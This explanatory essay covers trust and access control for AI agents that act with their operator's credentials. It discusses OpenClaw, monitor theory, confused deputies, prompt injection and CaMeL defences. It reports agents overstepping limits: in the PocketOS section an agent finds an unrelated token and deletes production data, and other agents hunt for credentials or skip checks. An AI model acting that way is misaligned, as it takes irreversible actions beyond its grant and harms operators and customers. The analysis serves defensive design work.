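# Trust and control when an AI agent acts with its operator's own authority

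## What it means for an agent to act with its operator's authority

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act through tools. It can send a message, edit a file, run a command or change a setting in a cloud account. Its operator is the person or organisation it acts for and whose credentials it uses. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that computer systems use to identify someone. Many agents have no credentials of their own, so a mail server or cloud provider treats their requests as it would treat the operator's.

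A party's authority here is the set of actions that other systems will carry out at its request. An agent has shared authority when it can do whatever its operator can do, usually under the operator's identity. This takes little setup and makes the agent useful almost at once, but the systems receiving the requests usually cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the operator's.

Writers in the field use "operator" to mean different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, uses the word for the organisation that configures and deploys an agent, and puts the human user in a separate layer above it. In a small firm, one person is often both operator and user.

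### The model and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a harness, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory, permission rules and the loop that runs them. In the cycle Surapani and colleagues describe, the harness shows the model a list of tool definitions, and the model emits a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result, which may shape the model's next call. The model therefore never accesses a file or server directly. Every action passes through a point where ordinary software could check it, but whether any does depends on how the harness is built and configured.

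OpenClaw is a useful real case because its maintainers have written so much about whom they trust and why. It is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through WhatsApp, Slack and similar apps. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot, and it took its present name in January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) reports that by August it was the fastest-growing project in the history of the code-hosting site GitHub.

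The agent's harness processes each message before the model responds. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the software converts the message to a common format, assigns it to a conversation and queues it so that two messages in one conversation cannot corrupt each other. It then assembles the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) from a base prompt, a list of available skills, some context files and any settings for that run. The model is specified in a configuration file by a provider, a name and a key. An operator can swap it in a minute, and the new model has the same tools and credentials as the old one.

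### A small firm with one agent

Suppose the owner of a small firm that sells software to other businesses sets up an agent. The agent can read the owner's mailbox and run commands in the firm's code repository (the store of the program's source and its history). It also holds an access token for the cloud account where the product runs and the customers' data is stored.

TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* lists sorting email, running reports and working with internal tools among the jobs that employees already hand to OpenClaw. But a single program that combines the three can read a contract, delete a branch of the code and switch off the product. The owner of the small firm has come fairly close to giving an agent unrestricted access to the business. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's own security adviser, told Infosecurity Magazine that "by no means" would he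 give such an agent "unfettered access to my business".

### How the agent comes to hold the authority

The simplest way to give an agent its operator's authority is to run it under the operator's user account. An operating system runs each program under an account and gives the program that account's rights over files, processes and the network. An agent that the operator starts from a terminal therefore has all of those rights without a separate grant. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scenario in which an agent with a developer's own privileges reads the file where the developer keeps cloud credentials. The operating system treats this as an ordinary local action, and the logs show only legitimate-looking tool calls. This route also tends to include the other three, because the agent can read any key on disk that the operator's account can read.

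Keys can also come from the environment. Environment variables are named values that the operating system attaches to a running program and normally copies to any other program that program starts. Developers often keep keys there to avoid writing them into the source code. According to OpenClaw's *Environment variables*, the software looks for them in the process that started it and in certain settings files. With one option switched on, it also runs the operator's login shell and imports any expected keys that are still missing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also inherits values from the user's shell, according to its documentation. An agent can therefore receive a key that its owner set two years ago for another program, without anyone deciding to give it that key.

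An access token is a more deliberate grant. The operator signs in to a service and approves the agent's access, and the service issues a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. OAuth is the usual protocol for this. A token can have a limited scope, such as reading mail but not sending it, and the operator can normally revoke it without changing a password. How narrow the scope is depends on what the service offers and how carefully the operator reads the approval screen. OpenClaw stores OAuth tokens and API keys (secret strings that identify the caller to a service) in a file on the machine it runs on, so their security depends on the security of the user account on that machine.

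Finally, an agent can act with its operator's authority through a logged-in browser. After a person signs in, a website recognises the browser by a small stored file, and whatever drives the browser is signed in as that person. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes three modes. The default is an isolated browser with no link to the operator's own sessions. The second attaches to the operator's real Chrome, and somebody at the computer has to approve the first connection. The third controls the same signed-in Chrome through an extension and works with nobody at the computer. OpenClaw's maintainers call attaching to the real browser higher-risk than using the isolated profile, since the agent can act inside the signed-in session. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser does not use the person's Chrome profile, while a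 separate Chrome extension can use an existing signed-in session. Such a session rarely has a scope. Some sites ask for the password again before a payment, but otherwise the agent can do what the person could do with a mouse.

The firm's agent uses three of the four. It runs under the owner's account, reads mail with a token, and has a cloud token in an environment variable. If the owner lets it use Chrome to fetch an invoice, it will use the fourth too.

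### Access control, ambient authority and trust boundaries

Access control is the mechanism a system uses to decide whether to carry out a request. Surapani and colleagues distinguish it from authentication and authorization, which people often confuse with it. Authentication establishes who is making the request, authorization determines whether that party may have the requested action done, and access control expresses and enforces that decision. An agent with its operator's credentials passes authentication because the credentials are real. But if the agent asks a cloud provider to delete a server, the owner's token shows only that the requester holds it, not that the owner wants the server deleted.

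Much of the authority in the example is ambient, meaning that it applies automatically to everything a program does. When the agent deletes a file in the repository, it presents no permission for that file. The operating system checks which account the program runs under and allows the deletion. A different design would require the program to present a grant for the specific object and action with each request.

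Ambient authority works tolerably well for people, who generally know why they typed a command. But an agent's call carries the same authority whether it came from the owner's request, a mistake by the model, or a sentence in a stranger's email that the agent treated as an instruction. The last case is prompt injection. It makes the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

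A trust boundary encloses the people and components that a system treats as equally trusted. Checks belong at the boundary, and there may be few or none inside it, so its placement matters more than almost any individual setting.

### What the agent can do, what it may do and what the operator wants

Three sets of actions are easy to confuse here.

- What the agent can do is whatever other systems will carry out if it asks. Its credentials and tools fix this.
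- What it is permitted to do is whatever the operator's rules allow, whether or not any software enforces the rules.
- What the operator wants done is what the owner would choose in this case, knowing the facts.

A rule enforced by software limits what an agent can do, while a rule that exists only in the prompt holds only as long as the model follows it. TechTarget recounts an example from early 2026, based on posts on X by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails from her main inbox although she had told it to wait for confirmation. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. This is one person's account, and it does not establish why the model went ahead. But it does show that the agent was able to delete mail before it had permission, and that nothing between it and the mailbox enforced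 her instruction.

The gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what its operator wants is harder to close. For example, the firm's agent might be allowed to change the code and deploy new versions, and it might deploy one that fixes a bug but also silently drops the last digit from every invoice. The agent would have broken no rule, but the owner would have refused the deployment if asked.

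### OpenClaw's trust model

An OpenClaw installation is centred on its gateway, the process that authenticates callers, routes messages and applies the rules about tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, which means a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Users who might be hostile to each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate operating-system accounts or machines.

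Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent that has tools shares that agent's authority to use them. The label that identifies a conversation only routes messages and gives no protection. By default, an agent outside a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach) can read and message every other agent's conversations on the gateway, including those of other users. Shell commands on the host machine also run without an approval prompt by default, which the maintainers say is intentional. An operator can turn approvals on, but the maintainers describe them as guardrails for the operator's intent and recommend sandboxes and separate hosts where a strong boundary matters.

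The small firm's owner could easily miss one consequence of this. Suppose the owner adds a contractor to the chat to ask about a bug. The contractor has no cloud account, but the agent has a cloud token. Unless the owner has restricted the agent's tools, the contractor can now ask it to do anything the token allows. The model might decline, but no access check would block the request if it didn't.

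The maintainers also list findings that they do not count as vulnerabilities. They close a report without action if it shows only that injected text steered the agent, without bypassing a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They do the same with claims that assume hostile users on one gateway, and with complaints about the default visibility of conversations. These exclusions are consistent because the maintainers define a vulnerability as a boundary that failed, and these cases involve no such boundary, so the operator still bears the risk.

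A single trust boundary is a reasonable model of a person and their assistant, but it fits less well when anyone with the person's email address can send text that the agent will read. The owner can decide who may message the agent, but not who writes to the mailbox. According to OpenClaw's own guidance, emails, web pages and attachments can carry hostile instructions even when only the operator can message the agent.

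OpenClaw's response to critics is also somewhat at odds with its stated defaults. For *Agents of Chaos*, a paper released in February 2026, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and reported serious failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad shell access, used no sandbox and then written as if this were the default setup. The complaint about disabled guardrails may well be fair. The rest of the objection is weaker, because OpenClaw's documented default for a single operator lets shell commands run without prompting, and its May 2026 guidance describes sandboxing as opt-in.

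The maintainers advise operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to think about the model last, assuming that somebody can manipulate it. This approach relies on controls as much as possible, but the owner of the small firm still has to ask which bad outcomes a setting can rule out, which it can only make rarer, and how much risk still depends on how the agent behaves within its permissions (the residual trust risk).

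To accept any of it, the owner needs some evidence about the agent's behaviour, most likely from having watched it work for a while, but the agent's software can change. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in 230 days, most of them within a day or two of the previous one, before a version in August 2026 that combined more than 16,000 sets of changes and touched every part of the software. The model behind the harness can change as well. Either change can produce behaviour drift, in which the deployed agent starts to act differently in the same kind of situation, while the mailbox, the repository and the cloud token stay connected. So the owner also has to ask how long this evidence remains valid.

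## Why a permission check cannot tell wanted actions from unwanted ones

A permission check decides from the facts that a system records about a request. One can write it as a function with four inputs:

decision = f(subject, object, right, context)

The subject is the party making the request, the object is what the request concerns (a file, a mailbox, a database), and the right is the permission the request needs, such as permission to read or delete. Context is anything else the system records, such as the time or the network address. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a simple version without context, in which the system keeps a list of subject, object and right triples and carries out an operation only if the matching triple is on the list.

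Suppose the owner of the small firm deletes an old test database that nobody uses. Suppose instead that the owner still needs the database, and the agent deletes it after misreading an error message. The agent presents the owner's token, so the check receives the same inputs in both cases and must either permit both deletions or refuse both.

A difference in context between two requests helps a permission check only if it corresponds to a difference in what the owner wants. Any two requests differ at least in their timing, but a rule against deletions at night would block both the agent's mistaken deletions and the ones the owner asked for before going to bed.

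Giving the agent its own account makes it the subject of the permission check, so the log can name it and the owner can cut off its access without changing their own. But if the account has the same rights as the owner's, the check still allows the agent to delete the database. A separate account also lets the owner give the agent narrower tokens than their own, and any protection comes from those narrower rights.

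Neither arrangement takes the owner's wish as an input. The owner could record an approval, and the check would then test whether that record exists. This helps, but an approval is only evidence of what the owner wants. An owner who told the agent to "tidy up the test databases" approved some kind of cleanup, but may not have meant to approve this deletion.

An instruction to delete a file can be ordinary housekeeping or an attack, depending on who gave it and what task it serves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines functions that trace an action to the inputs that caused it, trace those inputs to their sources, and compare the objectives of the user's request, the run so far and the single action. The paper calls these functions oracles because they specify the information a better decision would need, whether or not anyone can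 obtain it perfectly. No system records this information directly, so a defence has to infer it from the behaviour of a neural network. Even perfect oracles would leave a gap, because the framework takes the authorised objective from what the user typed, and the user might have typed something else if they had known all the facts.

Ignoring intent also makes a permission check dependable. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a vendor's paper, describes a control layer between agents and their tools that bases each decision on the proposed action, the policy and the state of the system. Identical inputs always produce identical decisions, so an operator can replay a decision later and find out why it was made. Fatmi deliberately leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope, arguing that judging it would undermine these guarantees. This seems right within that scope, because a component that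 estimates intent, as some classifiers do, can be wrong in ways that a list of permissions can't.

### What a monitor of the whole run can enforce

A more elaborate check could record everything the agent has done and use that record to decide each request. Schneider's paper gives the classic result on what such a check can enforce.

He treats each run of a program as a sequence of steps. An execution monitor observes the steps as they happen and halts the program before a step that would break the policy. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls and most of the protections in an operating system are monitors of this kind. A policy that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

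- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, meaning that it requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider proves that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. There are some safety properties that no monitor can enforce.

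Access control is a safety property, because the bad thing it rules out is an attempt at a forbidden operation. Schneider gives another example, a rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. In the small firm, this rule would stop the agent from mailing the source code to a stranger after reading it, but it would also stop the agent from answering a customer after looking up their contract. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but that the stricter policy may also forbid acceptable runs, or in the extreme case every run.

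The theorem leaves open the possibility that a monitor could enforce the owner's wishes. "Never delete a database that the owner wants to keep" has the form of a safety property, since the bad thing happens at a definite step. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which applies Schneider's limit to agents built on language models, classes staying within the user's task as a safety property too. A monitor could in principle enforce that property if it could observe what the user intends. But a real monitor observes only tool calls and their results. If two runs contain the same calls and results, it has to treat them alike, even if the owner would welcome one and be horrified by the other. So the argument about a single check also applies to a monitor with a perfect memory, because it still lacks information about what the owner wants.

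For some policies, even that information would not be enough. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning what someone can infer about secrets from a program's behaviour. Whether a secret influenced an output depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that happened. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for the busy slots affect which free slots it offers. Any single offer can look acceptable, so detecting a violation requires comparing two runs with the same free slots and different reasons. They prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations.

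The firm's agent could easily do something similar. For example, it might read in a misdirected email that a customer has no other supplier, and then quote that customer a price at the top of the permitted range. The quote itself would not break any rules.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, a later paper by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, considers more powerful monitors that can hold back a program's actions or insert their own. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime checks for tool-using agents, notes that these monitors can enforce policies outside Schneider's class. But the added power gives the monitor no new information about what the owner wants. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, most existing systems verify the safety of single actions, and none reliably connects this to the safety of a whole task at scale.

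### When the owner can write down the right action beforehand

One could even claim that any authority broad enough for an open-ended task also permits harmful actions. If this were true of everything an agent does, no set of permissions could make the agent both useful and safe.

A permission check can't separate wanted emails from unwanted ones. An agent that can write to customers in its own words can promise a refund that the firm can't afford, or describe one customer's contract to another. The owner can restrict the recipients, block attachments and limit the number of messages per hour, and each rule prevents some bad outcomes. But whether a reply is good depends on what the customer asked and what is true, and the owner can't specify that before the question arrives.

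A permission check cannot tell wanted code changes from unwanted ones either. A deployment that silently drops the last digit from every invoice can come from an edit to a file that the agent has to be able to edit. Automated tests would catch some such changes, but they check only part of the right result, and an agent that can write to the whole repository can usually change the tests too.

A permission check can largely tell wanted actions from unwanted ones when the task is as narrow as paying rent. Suppose the owner lets the agent pay only the landlord's account, once a month, up to a fixed amount. The agent could still pay a few days early, or pay during a dispute in which the owner meant to withhold the money. But the owner can work out the largest possible loss in advance and decide whether to risk it. The check doesn't have to assess intent, because the owner would accept nearly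 every action that passes it.

A permission check can tell wanted actions from unwanted ones only when the owner can describe the acceptable actions before the agent starts, using facts the check has access to. Paying the rent takes little judgement, so the owner can restrict the agent tightly. Many tasks take somewhat more judgement, but an owner can often make them easier to check by giving up some flexibility. For example, a firm might let its agent send payment reminders only from a fixed template, with software that compares the name and the amount with the firm's accounts. This stops the agent from inventing a debt, but also from replying tactfully to a customer who has just been in hospital.

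The principle of least privilege holds that each party should have only the access its task requires. Schneider argued that rules about files and processes can only approximate this minimum, and that rules using an application's own concepts, such as a payment or a delivery, can come closer.

Sharma and Grossman (2026) build AC4A, an access-control framework for agents along these lines. An AC4A permission pairs a resource with an action, so a user could allow an agent to create calendar events on 15 October and nothing else. When the agent makes a call, the framework works out which permissions the call needs and allows it only if the user's grants cover all of them. This check doesn't require trusting the agent or the language model behind it.

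Sharma and Grossman give two examples of actions that AC4A blocks unless the user has granted the permissions for them. In one, a user asks an agent to find a good flight, and it buys one. In the other, a user asks it to find room for a meeting, and it deletes other events to make room.

But suppose the agent's regular job includes moving meetings. It needs permission to write to existing events, and under the convention that Sharma and Grossman suggest, writing includes deleting. An application could prevent this by defining deletion as a separate action, but the agent could still make room by moving the owner's most important meeting to Sunday. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that AC4A can ensure that an action is within the granted permissions but not that it is the correct action, and they call access control "necessary but insufficient". They also assume that whoever grants the permissions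 grants the right ones.

### Four causes of a harmful action that the agent has permission to take

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for another token. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

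The second cause is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An agent might think that a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's code branch is its own. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

The third is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In the post, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it did not see misalignment of this kind in practice, although it tested each model for it before release. This is a developer's assessment of its own models at the time, and it may not hold for later ones.

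These categories overlap. In one of three past incidents that Anthropic attributes to overeagerness, the agent deleted branches from a remote repository because it misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds at least as much like a mistake. In a similar case in the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only their local copies. Another user could have typed the same words and wanted exactly what the agent did.

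A permission check receives the same inputs whether an unwanted action comes from a mistake, an injection or a misaligned agent. But the cause matters to an owner deciding how much authority to grant. A mistake might affect anything the agent touches, though usually something it touches often. An attacker with influence over the agent can look for the most damaging action available. So a powerful right that the agent almost never uses may add little to the risk from mistakes but a great deal to the risk from injection. Better information about the systems it works on would help an agent avoid mistakes, but it might only make a misaligned agent more effective.

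### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. Most public information about the agent's actions comes from the founder, Jer Crane. He was blaming two suppliers at the time and had contacted lawyers, so his account warrants some caution.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token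 to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed destructive operations, including deleting volumes. One request deleted the production data in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request was authenticated. The permission check worked as Railway had designed it, and the API honoured the request "the same way it would for a CLI command or a CI pipeline", that is, a command typed by a developer or run by an automated build.

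When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause because the model generated it afterwards in answer to his question. The rule that the agent quoted was about destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code, and does not cover deleting a cloud volume. If the explanation is roughly right, the agent was overeager in its search for a token and made an honest mistake about the volume.

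PocketOS most likely got all its data back after about two days, though the evidence for this is the word of PocketOS and Railway. In the meantime, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane wrote on 25 April, before the recovery, that the newest backup he could recover was three months old and that the company had gone back to it. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover its data from the past few months, citing Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which drew on Crane's post. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, wrote for ABC News on 29 April that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said Railway had restored the data. This took 30 minutes from when the two men got in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted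 company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

Controls would have removed three of the causes. The most obvious is the token's scope, although Crane and Railway disagree about it. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and says that this one had access to the whole account because Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both seem partly right, because Railway did offer tokens limited by where they could act, but Crane needed one limited by what it could do, so that it could change domains but not delete storage. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production might still have allowed the deletion.

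The deletion also took effect immediately. Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API had no such delay. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour window for the API. This control doesn't need to determine intent, because it delays every deletion and leaves the owner to reverse the unwanted ones. But it depends on somebody noticing in time and only suits actions that can wait, so it would do little for an email that a customer has already read.

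According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded and made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups too. If Crane had had a recent copy that the agent's credentials could not reach and that he could restore himself, the disruption would have been much shorter than two days.

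None of these controls would have changed what the agent set out to do. It met an obstacle in a routine task, looked for a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose, and chose an irreversible step to fix the problem. With a narrower token, the request would have failed, and the agent might then have asked for help or tried something else it was able to do.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security company Keeper Security, who calls the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". His description is fair because the token was meant for web domains. It would be less convincing if Crane had asked the agent to manage the company's production storage. The agent would then have needed the right to delete volumes, and Railway would have received the same request. The delay and separate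 backups would still have limited the damage, but no permission check would have stopped the agent from choosing the wrong volume.

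## Other people's instructions carried out with the operator's authority

The PocketOS agent deleted a production database without being asked to. An agent can also do damage by following instructions from someone who had no right to give them. This problem is much older than language models, and it has a good solution for ordinary programs.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a loss of data about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy changed a few inessential details in his account. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output.

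Tymshare had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. The statistics file was in the SYSX directory, so the company gave the compiler a licence to write to any file there. SYSX also contained the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the output replaced the billing records.

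Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers sometimes had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence.

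Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its licence and the customer who had started it. The compiler needed the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose. A request to open the billing file under the customer's authority then failed, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection.

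### Who borrows the authority

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a definition. Let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that a party p holds, where a privilege (o, r) is an operation o on a resource r. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it.
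3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of the request, D carries out o on r.

At Tymshare, U was the customer, D was the compiler, and the privilege was writing to the billing file.

Now suppose U is the owner of the small firm and D is the agent. The agent uses the owner's credentials, so it has no privilege that the owner lacks, and the first two conditions can't both hold.

But suppose that U is a stranger who emails the firm. The stranger can't delete a branch of the code or read the customers' data, but the agent can do both, and the email might lead it to. The stranger only has to write something that the agent will read, and doesn't need an account, a password or a flaw in the firm's software. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists this separately from token theft because the attacker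 never holds the credential.

The stranger also gains more access than Tymshare's customer did. The compiler's extra authority covered one directory, whereas the firm's agent can use the mailbox, the repository and the cloud account. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of text that can influence what it does next.

An agent that ignored every outside instruction would not be much use. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to set the oven to the temperature on the page. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

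This definition works poorly when outside text fills in the details of an action the user wants. In another of their examples, a user asks the agent to buy ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's goal. But their formal condition seems to allow it, because it accepts an outside source whenever the action serves the goal. The small firm would have the same difficulty with invoices, because a supplier has to tell it which bank account to pay, and a fraudster can do so in exactly the same words.

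### Why Hardy's remedy helps less with a language model

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, even if they knew the file's name. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. The resulting systems were usually smaller than those based on access lists because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms, although Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage.

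Gallo agrees that capabilities rule out the classic confused deputy in a single step. But the problem returns if a program keeps a capability and later uses it while handling an unrelated request. He proposes that each step in a chain may pass on only authority that it received from the step that caused it. If Cᵢ is the authority at step i, the rule is Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no later step can use a privilege that was missing from the original request. He leaves open how to build the mechanism that proves which step caused which.

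Gallo's rule would protect the small firm only if the owner's original request gave the agent little authority. If "deal with my email" lets the agent do everything the owner can, deleting a branch falls within C₀ and the rule permits it. No email could get a branch deleted if the request granted only the right to read mail and save drafts, and this is the argument for attenuated tokens.

Capabilities also depend on the program using each one for the right purpose. Tymshare's compiler could have done this easily, because its code would have fixed which capability to use for the statistics and which for the debugging output. A language model has no such fixed assignment. It receives the owner's request, the system prompt and the stranger's email as a single stream of text, and all of it can affect the next call. If the agent holds one capability for the mailbox and another for the cloud account,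 an email can lead it to use the cloud account capability, which is genuine and refers to exactly what the attacker wanted.

### The NCSC's "inherently confusable" deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an influential version of this argument in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never interpret the input as a command.

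David C argues that language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, but each of these adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a program like Hardy's compiler, but he thinks they can only make prompt injection less likely and less damaging. The system's owner has to manage the remaining risk, and if they can't tolerate it, he says, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

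He says only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate these attacks, and his argument applies only to the model itself. His main practical advice is to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the model's tools would allow, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

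David C also recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the small firm, the agent would lose access to the repository and the cloud account as soon as it opened a stranger's email. The email could then do very little harm. But the agent also couldn't read a customer's bug report and fix the bug, and the owner may have connected the mailbox and the repository to one agent for that purpose.

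### Planning before reading

Some designers try to keep more of the agent's usefulness by separating the part that decides what to do from the part that reads outside text. Willison proposed a two-model version in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into CaMeL in 2025, and David C cites their work as one of the first major publications on this kind of defence. So these designers mostly accept his view of the model and build the protection around it.

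*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. Suppose the owner asks the agent to find the accountant's address in the mailbox and send her the March invoices.

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request, but none of the mail, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
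3. When the plan needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the value requested, here an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the relevant policies to the labelled values and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can reach only the quarantined model. It might make that model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step that deletes a branch, because the plan was complete before the agent opened the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The agent's sequence of tool calls stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can affect which path the agent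 takes through the plan, but it can't add a new path. This guarantee doesn't require the model to recognise an attack.

Someone has to write policies that handle cases where an invoice would go to the wrong address. A policy could forbid sending invoices to any address that came from an email, but it would also block the owner's request. Banning all leaks would be too strict as well, because a customer who asks when an order will ship should learn something from the firm's data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead suggests that an injection matters if it lets the sender learn something about the user's data that no message from the sender could have revealed through the task itself.

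Policies also do little to control what a message says. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts a reply. An injection can still alter the draft, for example by hiding private information in it or adding instructions aimed at the user's colleagues. The agent would send the altered reply even though its plan was exactly what the user asked for.

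### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, while agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. In later tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues tried five models on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures exclude any further reduction the policies might cause.

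Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result shows that another step is needed. An ordinary agent can add the step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths that its planner anticipated. In several other runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the agent continued its fixed plan with that data.

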